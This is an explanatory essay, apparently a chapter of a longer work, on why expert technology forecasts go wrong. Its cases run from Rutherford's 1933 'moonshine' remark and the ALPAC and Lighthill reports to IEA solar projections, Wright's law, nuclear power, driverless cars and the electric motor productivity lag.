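On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about splitting atoms. Two physicists in his laboratory had done it the year before with a beam of protons, to sensational press coverage (New Zealand Geographic, *The importance of being Ernest*). Rutherford said that a proton might release more energy than it carried, but that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way", according to a report in *The Times* quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He was right, because very few of the protons in a beam split a nucleus. But he then extended his claim to every method, saying that anyone who looked for power "in the transformation of the atoms was talking moonshine".

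*Nature* welcomed the remark as a "timely word of warning". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) said experiments had proved the hopes were moonshine.

Rutherford's remark irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London. That autumn, while waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row, he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which Rutherford's laboratory had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those could split two more nuclei and release four, and so on, with no need for a beam. After eighty rounds there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

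Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. In December 1938, a year after Rutherford's death, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei split, and the first chain reaction took place in Chicago in 1942. Clarke therefore called Rutherford's mistake a failure of imagination. But Szilard reached the central idea within weeks, using facts that Rutherford knew, so the case fits that category less well than Clarke suggests.

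Rutherford's 1933 forecast may not have been sincere. Backreaction summarises the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, already describes him as doubtful that anyone could tame the atom, which is consistent with either sincere doubt or deliberate understatement.

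In 1939, three years before he led the Chicago experiment, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" when Szilard raised the danger. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's number may have been reasonable on the evidence he had, but his wording was misleading, because most people would take "remote" to mean far less than one in ten.

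### Missiles and the Soviet bomb

Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb to a chosen city would be impossible "for many years". He wished the public would leave it out of their thinking. The best rocket of the time, the German V-2, flew about 200 miles and often missed by miles, while an atomic bomb weighed more than four tons. Bush was right that nobody knew how to combine the two. But bombs became lighter, and hydrogen bombs became so powerful that a missile could miss by a few miles and still destroy its target. The Soviet Union flew a rocket that distance in August 1957, less than twelve years after the testimony. People can disagree about whether that counts as "many years", but Bush's advice to ignore the subject was bad.

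American analysts did not doubt that a Soviet atomic bomb was possible, but they misjudged when it would arrive. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Analysts who had not yet learned of the test repeated the same dates in a memorandum of 20 September.

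They had assumed a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back, and did not know how much its spies had learned about the American design. Their most probable date was four years late, but their "earliest possible" date was the worse error because it ruled out what had already happened. Bush did much better on this question than on missiles. In 1944 he and the chemist James Conant had warned that any nation with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

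### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the researchers expected to solve machine translation within a few years. By 1964 the government agencies paying for the work were losing patience. That April, at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, chaired the seven-member committee.

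In a paper for ALPAC, Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as turning text into useful text in another language without any human translation or editing. By that definition, no general scientific text had been machine translated, and Pierce saw no immediate prospect of it, because the Georgetown project still needed human editors after eight years of work. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, with no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The committee recommended spending instead on tools to help translators and on basic research into language and computers, whose problems it compared with those of particle physics.

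Funders acted mainly on the ALPAC report's criticism of machine translation. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". Soon after the report's publication, Nelson (1967) could list only a few American institutions with projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to *Machine Translation Resurrected* in The Scientist, the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985.

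Whether ALPAC was right depends on what "useful" means. The US Air Force and Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, were running translation systems in the 1960s. Hutchins (2014) describes the quality as disappointing but says it satisfied many readers who needed information quickly. In 1970 the Air Force replaced its system with a better one, Systran. The committee was wrong about rough translation from the start because it compared the machine with a human translator, much as the makers of 14-inch disk drives judged small drives by what mainframe makers wanted. Its scepticism about fluent translation of general text without an editor was justified for about fifty years, until companies adopted neural networks trained on very large collections of translated text.

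### The Lighthill report on artificial intelligence

By 1971 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months reading, writing letters and talking to people, and named about fifty people he had drawn on. He estimated that he had worked 39 days, at £12.60 a day, according to records examined in Agar's *What is science for?* (2020). Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) connects with the council's worries about cost.

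The council published Lighthill's survey, with replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was practical automation, such as machines that read print, and category C used computers to study the brain. He thought both deserved support. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to link the other two through programs that imitated general human abilities in small artificial worlds, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. He judged that it was failing.

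Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine items grows far faster than the number of items. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, a program must consider about 810,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and about 656 billion to look eight ahead, so faster computers add little depth. The programs that worked avoided the explosion only because people had given them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", and reported that most people who had studied the evidence thought it unrealistic to expect one in the twentieth century.

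The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, and useful programs did need a great deal of human knowledge. But Lighthill was thinking of knowledge that programmers would put in by hand. He thought a machine could learn to recognise words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Modern language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, using computing power that nobody had in 1972.

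The idea that like-minded colleagues confirm experts' views fits this case only partly. Lighthill was an outsider, and the researchers themselves told him they were disappointed. But he did rely on an earlier committee, citing ALPAC's verdict on translation. He added that nothing since had undermined it, although ALPAC's report had helped to cut off the research that might have.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, immediately replied to Lighthill that category B was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and that the practical work would not flourish without it. Donald Michie of Edinburgh complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill.

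British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a government programme revived the field in the early 1980s. Lighthill's influence may have extended beyond Britain, since *NLP Meets the World* (2025) cites an account that uses his words to explain the American cuts to AI funding in the 1970s.

| Judgement | What happened | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| ALPAC: no prospect of useful machine translation | Agencies already used rough translations; fluent ones came in the 2010s | Not at all for rough text, about 50 years for fluent text |
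| Lighthill: reading handwriting "completely out of reach" | A neural network read handwritten postcodes in 1989 | About 17 years, for digits |
| Lighthill: money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" | Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997 | About 25 years |
| Lighthill: chess masters easily beat programs | A program beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 | About 16 years |
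| Lighthill: no general-purpose program in the twentieth century | Broadly capable language models appeared around 2020 | Throughout the period he considered |

Lighthill was most accurate on the largest question, whether machines would soon match human intelligence. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. His forecast was much closer than theirs. A committee that cuts funding can make its own pessimism come true, but American laboratories kept working and still took about five decades, so the British cuts can't explain much of the delay.

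The trouble came when people extended Lighthill's verdict past 2000, the date beyond which he had refused to speculate. *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) still defended his argument as a refutation of AI, and dismissed deep learning, the method behind today's language models, as little more than a new name. General-purpose programs arrived only a few years later.

### What the famous cases can prove

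In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used the examples of Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers to argue that a leading expert's confident denial deserves limited trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used the same examples in a 2017 essay arguing that people may get no clear warning before human-level AI arrives. Both wanted readers to trust assurances that such AI is far away less, such as the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI, which said it was at least decades away.

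One critic, who largely agreed with that conclusion, thought the cases were weaker than they looked. Szilard had his idea because Rutherford's dismissal annoyed him, so the timing was not a coincidence and did not make the forecast especially foolish. Rutherford may not have meant what he said. Fermi's 10% could have been well calibrated. The evidence about the Wrights was Wilbur's 1908 recollection of telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. He may have said it in a moment of gloom, and he had never published it as a forecast.

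The more serious objection was selection bias, which also weakens popular lists of failed predictions. Ord and Yudkowsky had presumably picked these cases because they supported their point, and anyone looking could find four like them whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1%.

Several readers defended the original argument. If Fermi said "remote" when he meant 10%, he misled the public as badly as if he had misjudged the odds, and people who hear today's experts call something remote face the same problem. Even at 10%, Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely less than four years before he produced one, which suggests that the best-placed person in the world could not yet know the decisive facts. If a dismissal can provoke someone into proving it wrong, dismissals are also less reliable than they seem.

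One reader also argued that the selection problem can be answered. If only about a hundred technologies have been as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then the rate of such surprises is at least 2%, even if the examples were cherry-picked. That lower bound is sound if one accepts the count of a hundred and agrees that both were surprises. It makes a confident "impossible" unwise when the stakes are high, but it is far too low to support Clarke's law that such statements are very probably wrong. Wise's study is still the closest thing to a real count, and it found that predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change.

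## Why steady exponential growth is underestimated

Newcomb and Rutherford were judging machines that nobody had built. Solar panels, by contrast, had been on sale for decades by 2010, and anyone could look up how many the world installed each year. Official forecasters still got the next fifteen years badly wrong because they kept expecting a fast-growing industry to stop growing.

Suppose a country had 80 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of solar capacity last year and has 100 GW now. One forecaster notices that it added 20 GW and assumes it will add 20 GW every year, which gives 100 + 20t GW after t years. Another notices that it grew by 25% and assumes it will grow by 25% every year, which gives 100 × 1.25^t GW. Both forecasts fit the two years of data exactly.

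| Years from now | Adding 20 GW a year | Growing 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 125 |
| 3 | 160 | 195 |
| 5 | 200 | 305 |
| 10 | 300 | 931 |

The forecasts differ by 5 GW after one year, too little for anyone to tell which is right, but after ten years one is three times the other.

### Extrapolating by eye

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied how people continue exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises their findings. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it roughly as if the growth rate were βb instead of b, with β typically below 0.2. In the solar example b is 0.223, so someone with a β of 0.2 would expect growth of under 5% a year and about 156 GW after ten years, which is lower even than the straight-line forecast. Showing people more of the series did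 not help.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people underestimated exponential growth considerably less when it was shown as a falling series, such as the land available per person instead of the number of people per square mile. About a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers got the answer right.

The bias also shows up in people's finances. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to intuitively treat exponential functions as straight lines. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after the two economists accounted for many other differences. In a representative American sample, *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* classed about a third of people as fully biased, and a simple graphical aid made no difference.

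These experiments don't show that professional forecasters have the same problem, because the participants were guessing, whereas energy agencies calculate growth with computers. But a forecaster still has to choose a growth rate and decide whether to believe the result.

### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*, probably the most influential set of energy projections in the world. The IEA's projections for solar power are the best-documented case of an established institution underestimating exponential growth.

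The world added less than 20 GW of solar capacity in 2010, 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017, by the agency's own figures. Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology charted these numbers with the projections from successive outlooks. Actual installations climb steeply, while each projection starts at the latest figure and stays almost flat. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match what had happened, then projected roughly constant installations from there. Constant annual installations make total capacity grow in a straight line, as the first forecaster assumed.

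The IEA's 2018 outlook even projected a temporary decline. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), it showed annual solar installations falling to about 90 GW before growing again, although the world had installed more than that in 2017. In 2025 the world installed 655 GW.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, three researchers at LUT University in Finland, later checked every outlook published from 1993 to 2022. They reported in pv magazine that the agency's projections were largely right about total energy demand but far too low for renewable electricity, especially solar. Even its most ambitious scenario, the 2022 pathway to net-zero emissions, had solar installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. Annual installations almost reached that figure fifteen years earlier, although the world was not on a net-zero path.

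The agency has also overestimated some energy sources. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* (2025) points out that its scenarios for meeting climate goals have overestimated nuclear power since 2010, and that its outlooks of 2006–2008 projected a huge increase in coal power. Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney reviewed two decades of outlooks and saw a consistent bias towards futures that would disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. Such a bias can't fully explain the errors on solar, because Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace, which opposes fossil fuels, also made projections that were too low.

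### The agency's defence

After its 2018 outlook, the IEA answered its critics in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* It calculated that if growth continued at 27% a year, the rate of the previous five years, new solar would exceed 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. Its analysts did the exponential arithmetic correctly, so they had not fallen for the illusion that Wagenaar and Sagaria studied. But they did not believe the result, which is closer to what Clarke called a failure of nerve.

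The agency had reasons for its projections. The main projection in each outlook describes what would happen if governments roughly kept to their existing policies, and solar growth had depended heavily on policy. China alone accounted for 75% of the growth in the five years to 2017. The combined stated ambitions of China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union required only about 70 GW of new solar capacity a year. Falling costs also didn't guarantee growth. Onshore wind power kept getting cheaper, yet annual installations fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017. The agency also argued that solar power loses value as it spreads, because all the panels produce at midday, when electricity is already plentiful.

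The defence is partly fair, because a scenario that assumes unchanged policies isn't refuted when policies change. But governments' targets were a poor guide to what governments would do. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. Governments kept raising their targets as panels got cheaper, so assuming fixed targets meant assuming that falling costs would not affect policy.

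Koomey also argued that if policy had caused the growth, keeping the same policies should have kept some growth going, but the agency projected that it would stop at once. He suspected that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar a power grid could absorb. He had found similar limits in an American government energy model in the 1990s.

The agency also publishes projections that it does call forecasts. IEA's *Global solar PV market set for spectacular growth over next 5 years* (2019) forecast 1,200 GW of new renewable capacity by 2024. Forecasts in this series were also too low. In 2020 the agency expected the world to add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity between 2022 and 2026. A year later it expected 1,496 GW, and in 2022 it added another 424 GW, according to Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The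 agency attributed the 2022 increase to new policies and high fuel prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, but about half of the total increase came before the invasion.

These forecasts look even lower today. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* that the agency now expects 733 GW of new renewable capacity in 2026, down 11% from 2025. Additions in 2025 and 2026 would therefore total more than 1,500 GW, which exceeds the agency's 2021 forecast for all five years.

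By 2024, the IEA had revised its forecast for solar. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, found that in the new outlook, solar generation quadruples by 2030 and becomes the largest source of electricity by 2033.

### Wright's law

Solar panels sold quickly because they kept getting cheaper, and they got cheaper partly because manufacturers were making so many. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a regular relationship between the two, now called Wright's law or the learning curve:

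c = c0·Q^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units produced so far, c0 is the cost when Q is 1, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), lowering it by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, then 2^(−b) is 0.80 and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling. Koomey gives 20–25% as the historical range for solar panels.

Suppose that manufacturers have produced a total of 400 GW of solar panels, that a panel costs $1 per watt, and that the cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. The cost will be $0.80 at 800 GW, $0.64 at 1,600 GW and $0.51 at 3,200 GW. If manufacturers make 100 GW every year, they will take 28 years to reach 3,200 GW. If total production grows by 25% a year, they will take a little over nine. A forecaster who underestimates growth will therefore expect costs to fall too slowly, and may then use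 those high expected costs to justify forecasting little growth.

Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year when production grows exponentially. This is a general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip, so the two laws are hard to tell apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' forecasts for many technologies and found that in the vast majority of cases both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. It is also difficult to determine from the data how much production lowers costs and how much low costs raise production.

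The choice of curve matters a great deal for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* examines this choice for machines that make hydrogen from water. Forecasters can assume that all manufacturers learn together or that each region and design learns separately. Both assumptions are defensible, but they can give very different forecasts even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling.

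### Experts against cost curves

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such curves beat expert judgement for six energy technologies. Researchers had previously asked experts to estimate the future costs of each, with ranges. The paper made forecasts from various past years by applying Wright's law and Moore's law to the data available at the time, then compared these forecasts and the experts' estimates with actual costs in 2019.

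The curves' middle estimates were closer to the true costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. But both the experts and the curves underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies, markets and public attitudes changed across the whole energy sector at once, which would have pushed all six technologies off their earlier trends in the same direction. If so, these are not six independent tests, and the same result might not hold in another period. In the forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were still generally narrower than the curves'.

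Wind power offers a test of whether experts learn from such a miss. Researchers surveyed wind specialists in 2015 and again in 2020. Costs fell far more between the surveys than the first had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, and the experts responded by cutting their forecast for 2050 by half. They expected costs to fall a further 37–49% from the new, lower level by 2050, or roughly 2% a year. They had clearly taken the recent declines into account, but it won't be clear for years whether they had also corrected their habit of expecting progress to slow down. The energy agency's projections show that a forecaster can update many times without correcting that habit.

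Experts may do better if they are instead asked to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit needs customising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, describes a method that converts these ratings into a percentage fall in cost per doubling, using the records of similar technologies. When the researchers tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

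The larger models governments use to plan energy policy have made the same error as the experts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), by Way and colleagues, notes that most of these models have overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how quickly people would install them. Using methods tested on the histories of more than fifty technologies, the team estimated that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world many trillions of dollars, even before counting climate damage. But these cost forecasts depend on how much the world builds, which Wright's law can't predict.

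### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation also did much better than expert panels in Mullins's study of long-range forecasts. The most careful estimate of its reliability is in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each product, they repeatedly picked a past year, measured the average change over the previous five years, and projected it up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check against actual costs.

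In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts all later costs. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows faster because a wrong slope puts the forecast further off each year. For solar panels, whose costs fell by about 10% a year with yearly shocks of around 15%, a ten-year forecast based on five years of data would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3. With twenty years of data the factor would be about 1.8. Real errors were somewhat larger, because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs.

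The faster a technology improved, the less steady its progress was. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year with almost no noise, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell very quickly with equally large swings. So the fast-moving technologies that people most want to forecast need the widest margins of error. This also applies to extrapolating AI benchmarks.

The thirteen products that Farmer and Lafond left out show the method's main weakness. They included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by a factor of two or three while forecasters in the United States kept predicting about a third of the true figure. Farmer and Lafond chose which products to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A product that improved for ten years and then stalled might therefore never have entered the test, so the results probably make extrapolation look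 a little better than it is.

Their forecast for solar panels was, if anything, cautious. It assumed that prices would fall 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, which gives about $0.21 in 2026. In September 2026 European buyers paid around €0.11, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). American buyers, facing new import measures, were paying about $0.385. A cost curve describes what panels cost to make, but governments can still raise the price buyers pay.

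The choice of starting date can matter as much as the method. Annual solar installations grew by about 19% a year between 2010 and 2014, and by 34% a year between 2014 and 2017. Starting from the 97 GW installed in 2017, the first rate gives about 390 GW in 2025 and the second about 1,030 GW. The agency's own five-year rate of 27% gives 656 GW, almost exactly the 655 GW that the world installed. The close match was luck, as installations in 2020 were well short of the 200 GW that the same rate gives for that year. Still, even the worst of the three rates would have been wrong by a factor of less than two, while a flat line was wrong by a factor of nearly seven.

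No growth rate lasts forever. At 27% annual growth, the world would install about 24,000 GW of solar in 2040 alone, more than a third of the total capacity that Lopez and colleagues, who are optimistic about solar, expect by 2050. Growth that runs into a limit usually follows an S-shaped curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. At a tenth of the limit, the growth rate is still 90% of its initial value, so the early data look exponential and are almost no help in predicting where the curve will bend.

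Solar may have reached the bend in its growth curve in 2026. In June 2025 China, which installed more than half of the world's panels that year, replaced fixed payments for new solar projects with competitive auctions. Kizhakedath reports that China's installations in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier. At the start of 2026 BloombergNEF, a research company, expected the world to install 649 GW that year. It now expects 556 GW, whereas growth of 27% would have brought more than 830 GW. Its analysts wrote that after nearly two decades of underestimates, forecasts had finally been "too optimistic". They blamed saturated markets, low midday prices and governments slowing construction in response. The International Energy Agency had warned in its reply to critics that the annual market might "stagnate or decline", but by the time it did, the market was almost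 seven times as large.

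## Why working products and wide adoption are expected too soon

By 2010 solar panels were a finished product, and a buyer needed little more than a roof and a connection to the grid. With technologies further from everyday use, forecasters often make the opposite mistake and expect too much. They expect a product soon after a demonstration, or a changed economy soon after a product, and leave out the work in between. Engineers have to make the technology reliable and cheap. Other firms have to supply the equipment and train the people it depends on, regulators have to permit it, and users often have to reorganise their work around it.

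Each of these steps can be likely to finish on schedule even when the whole sequence is unlikely to. Suppose four steps remain, and each has a 70% chance of finishing on schedule if the earlier ones did. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

### American nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* puts actual capacity at 99 GW in May 1994. Utilities had completed no reactors ordered after 1973, so the total barely changed by 2000, and even the low end of the forecast was about eight times actual capacity.

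The commission was responsible for developing nuclear power as well as forecasting it, but it also had some evidence for its optimism. In 1962 it projected 40 GW by 1980, and in 1967 it doubled its projections. Orders soon overtook those as well. By the end of 1974, utilities had 232 GW of reactors running, under construction or on order. After two forecasts that looked too low, a much higher one must have seemed reasonable. But most of those reactors were not yet running, and twenty years later the country had less than half that capacity.

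The orders also gave a false impression of the cost. To get the industry started, Westinghouse and General Electric sold some plants at fixed prices, and building them cost the companies far more than they had expected. The plants looked competitive to utilities, although nobody had yet shown they could build one at that price.

The plants were also less reliable than they later became. American reactors produced more than 60% of their full output in only two of the years from 1973 to 1987. Some parts corroded faster than engineers had expected, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes that kept many plants shut for long periods. Meanwhile, demand for electricity grew more slowly, and utilities lost the near-guarantee from state regulators that they could recover construction costs from their customers.

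Official forecasters revised their numbers slowly. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the commission's 1974 forecast had a low case of 850 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. Its successor agency cut this to 625 GW a year later, which was still about six times too high. The International Energy Agency later raised its solar projections in the same piecemeal way. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

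### Driverless cars

A product has to work far more reliably than a demonstration, which only has to work once. Suppose a driverless car meets twenty awkward situations on each ride, such as a double-parked lorry or a cyclist without lights, and handles each one correctly 99% of the time. It will complete 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its rides without a mistake. That is enough to film a convincing demonstration but not to run a taxi service. To complete 99.8% of rides without a mistake, the car has to handle 99.99% of the situations correctly, so engineers have to remove 99 of every 100 errors. The last errors are usually the hardest to find because the situations that cause them are rare.

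In the 2010s, companies gave dates that left little time for this work. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, as saying in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list that gives no references, quotes Elon Musk of Tesla as saying the same year that complete autonomy was probably less than two years away. It also quotes John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, who predicted in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

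Urmson's remark was partly a statement of intent, so it may be unfair to judge it as a forecast. But in 2020, when his son would have turned 16, Waymo, the separate company that Google's project had become, offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix. Zimmer's forecast was much less accurate because it required millions of people to change how they travel.

The technology now works. Waymo gave 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, double the figure of a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury across 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas than human drivers would have had.

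The company's figures still show some of the missing steps. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider between July and September. Remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per hundred rides. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

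Regulators can also withdraw permission. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways because the cars had driven into construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The company then paused freeway rides everywhere. Roadworks are an example of a situation that is rare on any one ride but certain to come up over millions of rides.

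Waymo (2026) said in February that it was on track to give more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. California, which accounted for roughly two-thirds of its rides in the spring, reached about 357,000 a week in September. If California stays at that level, the rest of the country would have to rise from about 170,000 rides a week in the spring to more than 640,000 by the end of December to meet the target.

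### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions records that the United States has since gained practising radiologists and still has a shortage of them. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

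Hinton had based advice about employment on a forecast of what software would be able to do. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Software that reads scans faster may increase the demand for radiologists if doctors order more scans as a result. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that had followed the advice in 2016 would have started to run short of radiologists in 2021, the year by which Hinton expected they would no longer be needed.

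### Electric motors and the productivity lag

The electric motor is a well-measured case of slow adoption. It reached American factories in the early 1880s, but the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1900. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied around 80% at that time, and that electric motors reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

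The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft that drove the machines through belts, so the machines had to stand near the shaft. At first, owners mostly used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but left the layout unchanged. The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, on one floor, in a lighter building that didn't have to support shafts.

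To get those gains, an owner usually had to build a new factory, which made no financial sense while the old one still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced small ones. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, as the electric share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

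Rising wages were another cause. The First World War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s factory workers' hourly wages were 50–70% higher, after inflation, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently just as the new factories made that possible. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, so it is risky to assume that other technologies will take the same forty-odd years as the electric motor.

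The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson drew on this history to explain why productivity growth was so weak in the 2010s, when AI was improving quickly. In a 2017 paper, they considered whether the hopes for AI might be false, official statistics might miss the gains, or a few firms might be capturing the gains at the expense of others. They thought the most likely explanation was a lag, because companies have to invent new processes, retrain staff and reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity.

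Their later paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*, argued that this preparation also distorts the statistics. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. It buys new software and has ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. Production falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as output. If the company then produces $11.5 million the next year, measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the company is only 15% more productive than before the redesign. Measured productivity is too low at first and grows too fast later. After correcting for such investments related to computers and software, the paper found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

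In the early years, a technology whose benefits are delayed looks the same to forecasters as one that will disappoint. A prediction in 1910 that electric motors would eventually transform factories was right, but a claim in 1980 that nuclear power was merely delayed was wrong. Companies' spending on reorganisation is probably a better clue than productivity. Owners who are building new kinds of factory expect the gains to come, whereas American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1979.

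### Simon, Minsky and the first AI forecasts

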